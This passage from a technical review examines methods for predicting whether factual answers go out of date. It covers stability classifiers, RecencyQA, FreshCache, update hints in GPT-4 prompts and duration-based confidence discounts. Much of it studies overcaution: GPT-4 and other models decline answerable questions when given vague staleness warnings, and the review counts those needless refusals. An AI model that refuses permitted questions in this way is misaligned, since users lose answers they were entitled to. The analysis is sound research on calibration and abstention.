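| Random guessing | 0.637 |

Guessing gets a score as high as 0.637, probably because about three-quarters of the test questions belong to one group. EG-E5 closes about 74% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score, and GPT-4.1 closes about 47%. EG-E5 is also consistent across languages, with scores from 0.897 in Chinese to 0.913 in English.

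The comparison favours EG-E5, because it was trained on thousands of examples of the linguists' labelling, while the general-purpose models were given ten examples and a somewhat different definition. Their prompt said that changeable answers typically change within several years or less, and that stable answers almost never change. A fact that changes every fifteen years fits neither description, but it would fail the linguists' test for stability. Some of GPT-4.1's errors may therefore come from the difference in definitions. On questions from FreshQA, which have different labels, EG-E5 scored 0.848. Even that score may be slightly too high, because Pletenev and colleagues used those questions to choose between versions of the classifier.

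#### Typical errors

Superlatives cause errors in both directions. EG-E5 treated "What is the biggest star in the sky?" as stable, although astronomers keep finding larger ones, and "What is the oldest currency?" as changeable. It also treated some questions about living people as stable, such as how many works Stephen King has written, and treated the area of Liechtenstein as changeable.

Some errors would be hard to avoid for any classifier that is given only the question. Whether a list of someone's films is complete depends on whether that person is still alive and working. A question about the best actor of 2024 has a settled answer once the awards are over, but a classifier without the current date can't determine whether they are.

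EG-E5 wrongly marked stable questions as changeable about twice as often as it made the opposite error. If a developer used it to decide when a model should decline, these errors would cause needless refusals. Far more needless refusals would come from questions it correctly marked as changeable, because most changeable answers haven't changed yet.

### Does the score show what a model knows?

Pletenev and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the stability score helps predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six collections. They calculated five existing measures of uncertainty for each answer, based on how unsure the model was of its words or how much its answers varied between attempts. They trained simple classifiers, with and without the stability score, to predict whether the answer was right. In 16 of 18 comparisons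 (six collections, three ways of scoring), the best method used the stability score.

That sounds decisive, but the gains are small. The table gives the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones.

| Collection | Best without the stability score | Best combination with it | Stability score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
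| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| MuSiQue | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

On its own, the score is no better than guessing. Adding it to the other measures raises the best result by about 0.01 on average, which could easily be chance with 500 questions per collection. Changeability is especially unlikely to explain the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA, where only 0.1% of the questions are changeable. Three of the 16 wins, including the one for AUROC on TriviaQA, are ties to two decimal places.

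Six of the wins are on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where the stability score alone did best in four collections. These figures look wrong. AUPRC and AUROC normally rise together, but here the methods with a higher AUROC tend to have a lower AUPRC. Reversing the ranking when calculating one of them would produce this pattern. A random score would get an AUPRC about equal to the share of right answers. Llama answered about 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the stability score's winning AUPRC of 0.65 there is about what a random score would get.

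The third measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much discarding the most doubtful answers improves the average quality of the rest. Adding the stability score raised the best result by at most 0.02, and on Natural Questions the best result came without it.

The weak result makes sense, because whether an answer can change does not determine whether a model has learned it. A small model may never have learned the area of Liechtenstein, which is stable, while almost every recent model knows the name of a serving US president, which can change. Llama was somewhat more accurate on stable questions in all six collections, for instance 66% against 58% in TriviaQA, but that gap is too small to identify individual errors. Some of the gap may also come from outdated answer keys.

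The stability score is still useful for its original purpose, because a model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute. Across eleven models, uncertainty about the words of an answer correlated only weakly with the linguists' labels (0.17 to 0.35). GPT-4o's decisions to search the web follow the stability score much more closely.

### Predictors from 2026

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, March 2026) replaced the choice between stable and changeable with twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Its dataset, RecencyQA, labels each of 4,031 questions with the expected time until the answer first changes.

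Llama 3.3 70B produced RecencyQA's labels. Piryani and colleagues asked it about each question 13 times and kept the most common reply. Graduate students then labelled 240 of the questions, and their majority choice matched the model's label 76% of the time, or 81% if a neighbouring class also counted. A score on RecencyQA therefore measures agreement with Llama's estimates, which match people's only fairly well.

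Piryani and colleagues tested six open models and report accuracies from 24% to 52%, although a few combinations of model and prompt did much worse. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class for 52% of the questions when given examples, and the right class or a neighbouring one for 79%. Models can therefore usually tell facts that last for hours from facts that last for years, even if they can't tell a week from a few weeks. The researchers used newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to help label the questions but didn't test them as predictors, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

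For more than a quarter of the questions, the right class depends on the circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but not between them. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of the circumstances for each of these questions, each with a different right class. Gemma was right about 47% of the time with one description and 45% with the other, but right on both for only 15% of the questions. If the two results had been independent, it would have been right on both for about 21%. Gemma seems to predict a similar rate of change for each kind of fact and adjust it too little when the situation is unusual. A predictor with this weakness would miss changes during events such as elections and financial crises, when they matter most.

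None of these predictors accounts for the age of the available answer. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) does this for systems that store and reuse answers from web searches. It presents FreshCache, which estimates the chance that the web pages used for a stored answer have changed since the answer was stored. This is the third sense, "has changed", measured from the storage date instead of the training cutoff.

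The simpler version of FreshCache sorts each question into a class and uses a half-life *h*, the time in which half of the pages for that class change. For an answer of age *t*, the estimated risk is

risk = 1 − 2^(−1.5*t*/*h*)

The factor of 1.5 makes the system stricter with finished answers than with stored pages. It reuses an answer only if the risk is at most 10%, which gives the following limits.

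| Class of question | Half-life of pages | Longest time an answer stays in use |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days | About 2.2 days |
| Slow | 16 days | About 1.6 days |
| Medium | 15 hours | About 1.5 hours |
| Fast | 3 hours | About 18 minutes |

The top row shows a problem like the one with news edits. Answers to timeless questions don't go out of date in two days, but the pages they came from change all the time, because sites rotate banners and update view counters. Mansoor and colleagues used a small language model to classify 396 page changes, and it classified only 34.3% as affecting the answer. A system that declined whenever a page had probably changed would therefore refuse far too often. FreshCache can be this cautious because a false alarm only leads to another search.

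## Putting update predictions into the prompt

The simplest way to use a prediction that a fact will change is to write it into the prompt as an update hint. The model then gets an estimate for the specific text it is given instead of a general warning. Spangher and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with their news predictor. GPT-4 seemed likely to benefit because its own predictions about which sentences would change agreed only weakly with human labels.

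The hint made GPT-4 decline less often, and most of the refusals that disappeared were needless. The published tables don't give the size of this gain directly, and the test doesn't show whether the predictions caused it.

### The questions

Spangher and colleagues took pairs of sentences, each an old version and its revision. They had GPT-4 write five questions about each pair for each of three groups.

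- **No conflict:** GPT-4 saw only the old sentence and had to ask questions that the sentence directly answers, such as "What did the vehicle strike?"
- **Maybe conflict:** GPT-4 again saw only the old sentence, but had to ask questions whose answers could go stale. After a bombing, for example, it might ask how many people have died so far.
- **Likely conflict:** GPT-4 saw both versions and had to ask about information that changed between them, so that someone with only the old sentence would get the answer wrong.

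The last two groups overlap, since the instructions for both include the same example question, whether the White House is on lockdown and would turn a visitor away.

### The four prompts

GPT-4 then had to respond to each question given only the old sentence. Every prompt began with an instruction to answer from that sentence, but the rest of the prompt varied.

| Prompt | What it told GPT-4 about the sentence |
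|---|---|
| No warning | Nothing |
| General warning | It "might go out of date" |
| Update hint | It has a low, medium or high chance of a factual update, which could make some of its information outdated |
| True label | It does, or does not, have a major factual update |

The no-warning prompt told GPT-4 to try to answer directly and say nothing else. The other three told it to be cautious. It was to answer directly if the question would still be relevant even if the facts changed, and otherwise to say only that it didn't have the most up-to-date information.

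That fixed reply is less helpful than the ideal reply Spangher and colleagues describe in the White House case. The ideal reply also warns the visitor that the situation might change quickly.

### How GPT-4 graded the choices

GPT-4 was also the grader. It saw the old sentence, the revised sentence and the question, and made two judgements:

1. Can the old sentence alone answer the question?
2. Is the answer consistent with the revised sentence?

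The right choice was to answer if both judgements were "yes" and to decline otherwise. Spangher and colleagues labelled 100 questions by hand to check the grader and report a kappa above 0.74 for both judgements. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

The grader did not see GPT-4's reply, so the test scores only the choice to answer or decline. In the counts below, an answer is good if GPT-4 should have answered the question and bad if it should have declined, whether or not the answer's content was correct.

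### The published results

Spangher and colleagues give these refusal rates.

| Prompt | No conflict | Maybe conflict | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| General warning | 30.0% | 87.1% | 98.8% |
| Update hint | 10.6% | 74.1% | 95.9% |
| True label | 12.4% | 75.9% | 94.1% |

Compared with the general warning, the hint led GPT-4 to decline about a third as many no-conflict questions and nearly as many likely-conflict ones. Refusal rates don't show which refusals were right, so these favorable results aren't enough to establish that the hint worked. A second table gives the share of right choices, labeled micro F1.

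| Prompt | No conflict | Maybe conflict | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 55.9% | 8.8% | 38.8% |
| General warning | 52.9% | 90.0% | 64.7% |
| Update hint | 59.4% | 90.6% | 67.1% |
| True label | 57.6% | 90.0% | 66.5% |

Spangher and colleagues did not publish counts of correct and needless refusals, but the two tables together give enough information to work them out. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

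### Recovering the counts

Every percentage in both tables corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 170. In each group, that would be five questions about each of 34 sentences, for a total of 510 questions across all groups.

Without a warning, GPT-4 answered every question, so its share of right choices equals the share of questions it should have answered. That share is 95 of 170 in the no-conflict group. Under the published headings, it is 15 in the maybe group and 66 in the likely group. This is odd, because GPT-4 wrote the likely-conflict questions to ask about changed information, so refusing should be the right choice for more of them.

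The headings also lead to an impossible result. With the hint, GPT-4 declined 126 of the maybe-conflict questions (74.1%). Even if all those refusals were right and GPT-4 also answered all 15 questions it should have answered, it could have made at most 141 right choices, but the second table lists 154 (90.6%).

The contradiction disappears if the "maybe" and "likely" columns are swapped in one of the tables. The mistake is most plausibly in the table of right choices, since the refusal rates rise from one group to the next as expected. Switching those columns makes the share of questions that GPT-4 should have answered fall from 56% in the no-conflict group to 39% in the "maybe" group and 9% in the "likely" group.

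#### One cell worked in full

With the hint, GPT-4 declined 18 no-conflict questions (10.6%) and made 101 right choices (59.4%). It should have answered 95 of the questions and declined the other 75. Let *c* be the number of correct abstentions and *n* the number of needless refusals. Then

*c* + *n* = 18

*c* + (95 − *n*) = 101

The second equation counts the right choices, which are the correct abstentions plus the questions GPT-4 should have answered and did. It simplifies to *c* − *n* = 6, so *c* = 12 and *n* = 6. GPT-4 therefore gave 75 − 12 = 63 bad answers and 95 − 6 = 89 good ones.

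The published macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for declining and for answering, provides a check. In counts, F1 is twice the number of right choices of one kind, divided by the number of times GPT-4 made that choice plus the number of times it should have:

F1 for declining = 2 × 12 / (18 + 75) = 25.8%

F1 for answering = 2 × 89 / (152 + 95) = 72.1%

The average is 48.9%, which matches the published figure. With the columns swapped, the same method reproduces the macro F1 in all twelve cells.

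#### The totals

| Prompt | Correct abstentions | Needless refusals | Bad answers | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0 | 334 | 176 |
| General warning | 272 | 95 | 62 | 81 |
| Update hint | 250 | 57 | 84 | 119 |
| True label | 249 | 61 | 85 | 115 |

Compared with the general warning, the hint led GPT-4 to refuse 38 fewer questions needlessly but answer 22 more that it should have declined. The needless refusal rate fell from 54% to 32%, while the share of questions GPT-4 declined among those it should have declined fell from 81% to 75%. Because these changes partly cancel out, correct choices rose only from 353 to 369 out of 510.

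A crude rule of answering every no-conflict question and declining all the others would have produced 354 right choices, one more than the general warning and 15 fewer than the hint.

### Where the gain came from

The hint's effect varied between the groups. In the last two columns, the first number is for the general warning and the second is for the hint.

| Group | Questions to answer | Questions to decline | Needless refusals | Bad answers |
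|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 95 | 75 | 28, 6 | 52, 63 |
| Maybe conflict | 66 | 104 | 52, 39 | 8, 17 |
| Likely conflict | 15 | 155 | 15, 12 | 2, 4 |

More than half of the reduction in needless refusals came from the no-conflict group. In that group, GPT-4 with the general warning had declined 31% of the questions it should have declined and 29% of those it should have answered, which is barely better than choosing at random. It would have made more correct choices by answering everything. In the likely group, the general warning made it decline all 15 of the questions it should have answered.

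The refusals that remained with the hint were much better targeted than random ones. Simply making GPT-4 less cautious would have removed correct and needless refusals roughly in proportion. For example, if a developer had used the general warning on a random 60% of the questions and no warning on the rest, GPT-4 would have made about 57 needless refusals, the same number as with the hint, but only about 163 correct refusals instead of 250.

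By comparison, *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models given retrieved documents decline to answer, found that training models to abstain made them decline more answerable and unanswerable questions alike, without improving the tradeoff. One trained model with 3 billion parameters declined 395 questions that it could have answered. Other systems got 65.7% of those right, close to their 68.5% on all the answerable questions, so the trained model was mostly not singling out hard questions. However, it had been trained to answer only from the documents, while the test also accepted answers from memory.

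Random refusals are an easy standard to beat. The test didn't include a more mildly worded general warning, which might also have led GPT-4 to drop its least justified refusals first. The test therefore shows that the hint prompt sorted questions better than the general warning tested, but not that the update prediction was the reason.

### The prediction or the wording?

The general warning is that the sentence might go out of date, which suggests that all of it is suspect. In the hint prompt, the warning is that an update could make "some of the information" outdated. That wording is a reason to keep answering questions about the rest of the sentence, such as what the vehicle struck, even without the words "low", "medium" or "high". The difference in wording alone could explain part of the fall in needless refusals.

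GPT-4 declined similar numbers of questions in the three groups with the hint (18, 126 and 163) and with the true label (21, 129 and 160). The hint came from a predictor that misses many updates, while the true label recorded whether an update had happened. If GPT-4 had relied heavily on this information, the true label should have done clearly better. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the hint's three levels were easier for GPT-4 to use than the label's plain yes or no. It is at least as plausible that both prompts worked mainly because of something they shared, such as a further line explaining what an update might mean.

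The hints may not have varied much either. Spangher and colleagues tested mainly on sentences with a high predicted chance of an update, and they don't report how many sentences received each level. If most of the hints were "high", GPT-4 should have declined more often than after a vague "might", but it declined less often in all three groups. The test also used only sentences that editors had changed, so if most of those changes were factual, GPT-4 would have received nearly the same true label every time.

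The comparison with no warning is even harder to interpret. That prompt told GPT-4 to answer directly and gave it no way to decline, so the 0% refusal rate was almost guaranteed and doesn't show how often GPT-4 would decline by default. Giving a model a way to decline can itself have a large effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an extra option to true-or-false questions, and accuracy dropped sharply because models chose it even for problems they could solve. Some of the 95 needless refusals under the general warning may have the same cause, since that prompt supplied a ready-made refusal.

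### A label for the sentence, not the question

The hint led to five more right choices than the true label did, so the true label can't be an upper bound on what a perfect predictor could achieve. Spangher and colleagues intended it as one, and they describe the hint as nearly reaching it.

This is because the label describes the sentence, whereas GPT-4 has to decide whether to answer a particular question. For the White House sentence, GPT-4 would get the same label whether the question was about visiting or about what the vehicle struck. The label indicates that something changed but not what, so GPT-4 has to infer that.

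Sentences like this are common. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) found that a third of the statements in a sample contained at least two pieces of information that stay true for different lengths of time, so no single hint can suit every question about such a statement. Telling GPT-4 whether the answer to the particular question had changed or was missing would give a real upper bound. A model that followed such a label would make all 510 choices correctly, compared with 364 for the true label in this test. Better predictions could therefore help much more than one would expect from the near-tie between the hint and the true label.

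### Which questions GPT-4 should have declined

The grader marked 75 of the 170 no-conflict questions as ones to decline, even though all 170 were supposed to be safe to answer. One cause is that GPT-4 wrote the questions without seeing the revised sentence, so it couldn't avoid the facts that had changed.

Another cause may be the grading prompt. Spangher and colleagues describe the second judgement as whether the answer is consistent with the revised sentence, but in the prompt they asked whether the *question* "ask[s] about something that is factually consistent" with it. If an editor cut a detail that was still true, the grader might say "no", and a good answer would count as bad. Conversely, the revised White House sentence mentions the lockdown, so the grader might say "yes" to a question about the lockdown even though the old answer is wrong.

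This affects how much harm the hint seems to do, since 11 of the 22 extra bad answers are in the no-conflict group, and some of those may have been correct and harmless. The hand-labelled sample is somewhat reassuring, but with a kappa just above 0.74 the grader could still have made a fair number of errors, and the published figure doesn't show how well it did in each group.

A language model used as the grader may also ignore the reference answer when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, though this risk is probably smaller here. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that such graders were more likely to ignore the reference on long-standing facts than on rapidly changing ones, and most of the facts at issue in news reports change rapidly.

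#### Missing information

Many of the questions that GPT-4 should have declined probably had no outdated answer. One example from the likely-conflict group is a question about whether anyone was injured in an earthquake in Turkey. The old report says that the earthquake scared residents and damaged buildings but doesn't mention injuries, while the revised report says that at least ten people were injured. In another example, the question is whether Turkey's emergency agency was taking precautions, and again only the revised sentence has the answer.

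GPT-4 should decline both questions, but it could do so simply because the sentence doesn't contain the answer, without predicting whether anything was likely to change. Ordinary reading comprehension may therefore explain much of the high refusal rates in the likely group. The published tables don't separate the two kinds of question, so they can't show how many *outdated* answers any of the prompts prevented.

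### Thirty-four sentences

The 510 questions also provide less evidence than 510 independent questions would. If they come from 34 sentences, each sentence has 15 questions with the same topic and hint, so one lucky or unlucky hint could affect all 15.

If the questions were independent, the fall in the needless refusal rate would be roughly four standard errors, and the rise in the rate of bad answers roughly two. A standard error is the typical size of a chance difference. Because questions about the same sentence tend to get the same kind of response, the true standard errors could easily be twice as large. But GPT-4 responded to the same questions under each prompt, which makes the comparison more precise. The fall in needless refusals is probably real, but the rise in bad answers could be partly chance.

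These findings all concern one old model, and newer models differ widely in how readily they decline. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on retrieved documents in English and Japanese, measured how often models declined to answer although they had enough information. The rate was 26% for Claude Sonnet 4, 21% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12% for a large Qwen3 reasoning model. A hint that reduces caution would therefore have many more needless refusals to correct in Claude Sonnet 4 than in the Qwen3 model.

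### What a cleaner test would need

The most important change would be to keep the wording of the prompts identical and vary only the estimate. Each question could appear once with the predicted level, once with a level taken at random from another question, and once with a statement that no estimate is available. If the predicted levels did no better than the random ones, the benefit would have to come from the wording. The four prompts in the original test don't allow this comparison.

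The estimate should also be about the answer to the question. The labels from Pletenev and colleagues and from Piryani and colleagues would be a start, but they cover whole questions and don't depend on a source sentence. A test with news needs labels for whether the answer in a particular report still holds. Basing those labels on the actual revisions would then give a true upper bound.

People should check whether the old sentence answers each question and whether the revision changed that answer. Questions with missing answers should be grouped separately. The test should include many more sentences, with only a few questions about each, and some sentences that never changed. It should also run on several current models and check the content of their answers.

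*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, already uses part of this design. The model must enter "answer" or "abstain" in a separate field, so researchers don't have to infer its decision from the wording of its response. Each question is presented with four sets of passages: fully supportive, partly degraded, missing the answer, and misleading. In the misleading set, a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one. A test of outdated information could use the earlier answer instead, but it would also need a way to tell the model how much time had passed.

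### The closest published tests

No published study appears to combine all of these features, but two from 2026 test parts of the idea. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used 50 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed. Each model saw the same old evidence in two prompts that differed only in the date, and had to choose between the old and the new answer each time. One date was from when the evidence still applied, and the other was from after it had been replaced. Two further versions of the prompt also included when the evidence stopped applying, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

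Each score below is the share of old answers given while the evidence was valid minus the share given after it had been replaced. A model that always switched at the right time would score 1, and one that ignored the date would score 0.

| Model | Dates only | Time limit in a sentence | Time limit in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
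| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The large models hardly reacted to dates alone but switched answers almost perfectly when given the time limit. This suggests that a capable model can act on information about change if it is explicit and concerns the fact in question. The true label in the GPT-4 test did not concern that fact. An update hint is weaker than a time limit because it gives only the probability that a fact has changed. The study didn't test such hints, and it required the models to choose an answer, so it can't show when they would have declined.

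Ahmed and colleagues confirm that the wording of the prompt matters. They gave small models outdated medical documents on questions that the models had answered correctly without them. Llama 3.1 8B then got 30% wrong, but 66% when the prompt also told it to follow the document if it conflicted with what the model knew. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 37% and 75%. The documents and their dates were the same with and without the added instruction.

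Judging a document outdated didn't protect the models either. In a separate prompt, the same Llama model classed all 87 outdated documents as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had previously got right.

In *When Facts Change*, Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) tested whether models would use their own sense of which facts change when given passages that conflicted with what they had learned. Some passages reported real changes from 2025, which the models should have accepted, and others made false claims about stable facts such as birthplaces, which they should have rejected. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that added the current date and the training cutoff, and with another that also asked the model to consider whether the answer would change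 over time.

With the last prompt, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning that considered whether a fact could change in order to handle real changes rose from 20% to 61%. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 64% to 75%, but the dates alone had already raised it to 71%. Its accuracy on the false claims about stable facts stayed at 34%. The other models' gains were also small or inconsistent, except for GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy on real changes rose from 52% to 72%.

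Wallat and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning under the ordinary prompt. When the passage contained a false claim about a stable fact, the model considered whether the fact could change in 79% of cases, but used that judgement to accept or reject the passage in only 3.5%. A model could also repeat an update hint in its reasoning and then ignore it, so a test of hints has to score the model's final choice.

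## Lowering confidence according to how long a fact lasts

A developer can decide outside the model whether to give an answer, rather than put a hint in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. The developer takes the model's confidence in the answer, lowers it according to how likely the fact is to have changed, and withholds the answer if the result falls below a threshold. Zhang and Choi introduced this method in 2023, in the paper that also reports GPT-4's refusals.

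Newer evidence supports doing the calculation outside the model. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested 13 models on conversations with a time-dependent rule, such as a ban on drinking in the two hours before a sedation appointment. When asked directly, the models worked out the elapsed time correctly in 92.4% of cases. But when a user was about to break the rule, or already had, and asked only for practical advice, the models gave a warning 30.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 84.9% of the time and no other model reached 50%, so the weakness may fade as models improve. These rules concern safety rather than outdated facts, but a model with old information also has to account for a time gap that the user doesn't mention.

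### Predicting the duration

Zhang and Choi call their task fact duration prediction: given a fact, estimate how long it stays true. Their predictor works in three steps.

1. An existing model turns the question and answer into a statement, such as "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens." This one stayed true for four years.
2. The system adds the word "lasting" and two blanks, one for a number and one for a unit of time.
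3. BERT, a small language model that Google trained to fill in blanks, represents each blank as a list of numbers. A small network converts the average of the two lists into a duration.

One version of the predictor outputs a single duration. The other gives a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries.

The training data consisted of 11,708 facts from Wikidata timelines and 24,089 sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each fact came with the time between the start of one answer and the start of the next, and each sentence mentioned a length of time, such as the 12 months of a goalkeeper's new contract. Zhang and Choi then tested the predictors on SituatedQA.

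| Predictor | Average error, 13 durations | Average error, single duration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on news | 8.8 years | 9.0 years |
| Trained on Wikidata | 8.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Trained on both | 8.4 years | 8.2 years |

Predicting the average duration for every fact produced an average error of 10.6 years. A few very long-lasting facts account for much of these average errors, so an error above eight years does not necessarily make the predictions useless for deciding whether a fact still holds after three. Even always choosing the closest of the 13 durations would give an average error of 4.2 years.

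The trained predictors look better on another measure: they came within three years of the right duration for up to 65% of the facts, compared with 11% for the average-duration baseline. But that baseline is weak, because the same long-lasting facts pull the average far above the typical duration. Many of the facts last between one and ten years, so guessing four years every time would probably have scored much better than 11%.

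### Two ways to discount

Let *c* be the system's confidence that its answer was right at the training cutoff, *m* the time since then, and *D* the unknown duration of the fact. With a probability for each duration, the calculation is

discounted confidence = *c* × P(*D* > *m*)

With a single predicted duration *d*, it is

discounted confidence = *c* if *d* > *m*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a system has a confidence of 0.8 in an answer, and the fact has a 35% chance of lasting more than three years. Three years after the cutoff, the discounted confidence is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would now decline to answer. If its confidence in another answer is only 0.6, but that fact has a 95% chance of lasting as long, the discounted confidence is 0.57 and the system would answer. The discount reverses the order of the two answers, and this reordering could improve the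 system's choice of which questions to decline.

The product is the chance that the answer is still right, provided that *c* doesn't already reflect how changeable the fact is. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that the confidence of six language models differed between changeable and unchangeable facts, so the formula may discount some facts twice. The overlap is probably small, because Pletenev and colleagues measured weak correlations between uncertainty and changeability.

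The version with a single duration changes confidence abruptly. After three years, it leaves confidence unchanged if the predicted duration is 3.1 years and sets it to zero if the prediction is 2.9. But the prediction doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is correctly above or below the time that has passed. Zhang and Choi's predictor estimated a duration of one year for the holder of the NFL record for passing yards. The actual duration was three years, but the system was still right to lower its confidence, because Drew Brees had overtaken Peyton Manning by 2021.

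### Results from 2018 to 2021

Zhang and Choi applied the discount to two older question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018. T5 answers from memory, and DPR looks up passages in a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. On the 322 SituatedQA questions, T5's accuracy was 36.0% when graded against the 2018 answers but 17.4% against those from 2021. DPR's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1%. A separate program, also trained on the 2018 answers, supplied the confidence scores, so the scores didn't fall with accuracy.

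The main measure is calibration error. To calculate it, Zhang and Choi sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into ten equal groups, and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. For the last measure, they chose the confidence threshold at which 55% of the answers given would have been right in 2018, then kept that threshold for 2021. Ideally, 55% of the answers given in 2021 would also be right.

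Each cell gives the result for T5, then DPR.

| Adjustment | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy at the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265, 0.433 | 0.766, 0.629 | 27.2%, 22.4% |
| Equal cut for every question | 0.180, 0.259 | 0.757, 0.627 | 30.5%, 25.6% |
| Individual cut, from probabilities | 0.131, 0.235 | 0.765, 0.654 | 29.3%, 43.5% |
| Zero after the predicted duration | 0.185, 0.268 | 0.709, 0.601 | 32.4%, 26.1% |
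| Zero for every answer known to have changed | 0.116, 0.172 | 0.749, 0.708 | 47.8%, 38.7% |

Lowering confidence according to how long each fact lasts roughly halved the calibration error, bringing it back to about its 2018 level (0.13 for T5 and 0.22 for DPR). A developer could then rely on the confidence scores about as much as before the facts changed.

This improvement in calibration is of limited use for deciding when to decline. A developer who is free to choose the confidence threshold needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. The discount did not improve that separation overall for T5, whose AUROC stayed at about 0.77, and it raised DPR's AUROC by only 0.025.

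Even setting confidence to zero for every question whose answer had changed lowered T5's AUROC slightly. This can happen only if some of T5's answers to those questions were right in 2021, perhaps because it had picked up newer answers than those in the 2018 answer key. As with GPT-4, the labels only roughly match what the system had learned.

### Individual and equal cuts

The equal cut, the numerical counterpart of a general warning, subtracts the same amount *v* from every confidence score *c*, with a minimum of zero. If the model answers when the reduced score is at least 0.5, the cut only raises the threshold for *c* from 0.5 to 0.5 + *v*. Zhang and Choi set *v* so that the equal cut and the individual cut reduced total confidence by the same amount.

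The equal cut achieved 63% of the individual cut's improvement in calibration error for T5 and 88% for DPR. Most of the problem was that both systems had become too confident overall, which can be corrected without knowing which facts change. However, the size of the equal cut came from the duration predictor. Without a predictor, a developer would need recent answers to set it.

The equal cut even gave T5 slightly higher accuracy at the fixed threshold, although the 1.2-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. DPR did better with the individual cut, but its 43.5% seems partly due to luck, because it is higher than the 38.7% DPR reached when Zhang and Choi used the actual changes. They don't report how many answers cleared the threshold, but with only 322 questions there can't have been many.

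Very blunt cuts in confidence can also reduce calibration error. In another variant, Zhang and Choi averaged the predicted durations, weighted by probability, and set confidence to zero if that average was shorter than the gap. This lowered DPR's confidence by 49 percentage points on average. Its calibration error fell to 0.177, better than with the individual cut, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.641. Zhang and Choi describe this variant as worse than using the full set of probabilities, which is true for ranking answers but not for DPR's calibration error. Anyone choosing a method for declining should therefore check how well it separates right answers from wrong ones as well as how well calibrated it is.

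### How long the fact has already been true

The method's main flaw is that it ignores how old the fact was at the cutoff. A duration runs from the moment a fact becomes true, but the formulas compare it with the time since the cutoff. Zhang and Choi acknowledge this, using the question of when a volcano last erupted in Iceland as an example. The system's answer was 2010, and the predictor gave it a duration of ten years. That is longer than the three years since the cutoff, so the system kept its confidence. But the ten years ended in 2020, and the question was dated 2021, after a new eruption that March.

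Let *a* be how long the fact had already been true at the cutoff. The system needs the chance that the fact lasts for a further *m*, given that it has already lasted for *a*:

P(*D* > *a* + *m* given *D* > *a*) = P(*D* > *a* + *m*) / P(*D* > *a*)

For example, suppose an official serves a fixed four-year term and cannot be re-elected. Two years after the cutoff, a user asks who holds the office, and the model's original confidence is 0.8.

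| Time in office at the cutoff | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three years | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The original formula doesn't lower confidence here, because the four-year term is longer than the two years since the cutoff. But an official who had served three years at the cutoff left office a year later. If the start date is unknown and every point in the term is equally likely, half of such officials would still be in office, so confidence should be halved.

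Zhang and Choi expected the error to be smaller when the gap is short compared with typical durations, and it is in this example. If the start date is unknown, the chance that the official is still in office is 1 − *m*/4. This chance is 94% after three months, close to the original formula's 100%, but only 25% after three years.

Ignoring a fact's age can also cause needless refusals. Suppose half the facts of some kind last one year and the other half last twenty. A new fact has a 50% chance of lasting three years, so the original formula halves the confidence, whatever the fact's age. But a fact that was already five years old at the cutoff must be one of the long-lasting ones, so it will certainly last another three.

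A fact's age can be ignored only if the fact is equally likely to change in any month, however old it is. The half-lives that Mansoor and colleagues use and a change-rate baseline from Elbadry and colleagues both rely on this assumption.

### Lifetimes measured from data

Real facts often don't behave that way. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) measured how long information lasted in 107 Wikipedia articles and the records of 1,163 simulated patients, using survival analysis (statistical methods for estimating the time until an event). In this analysis, an item that nobody has replaced yet counts as having lasted at least until now.

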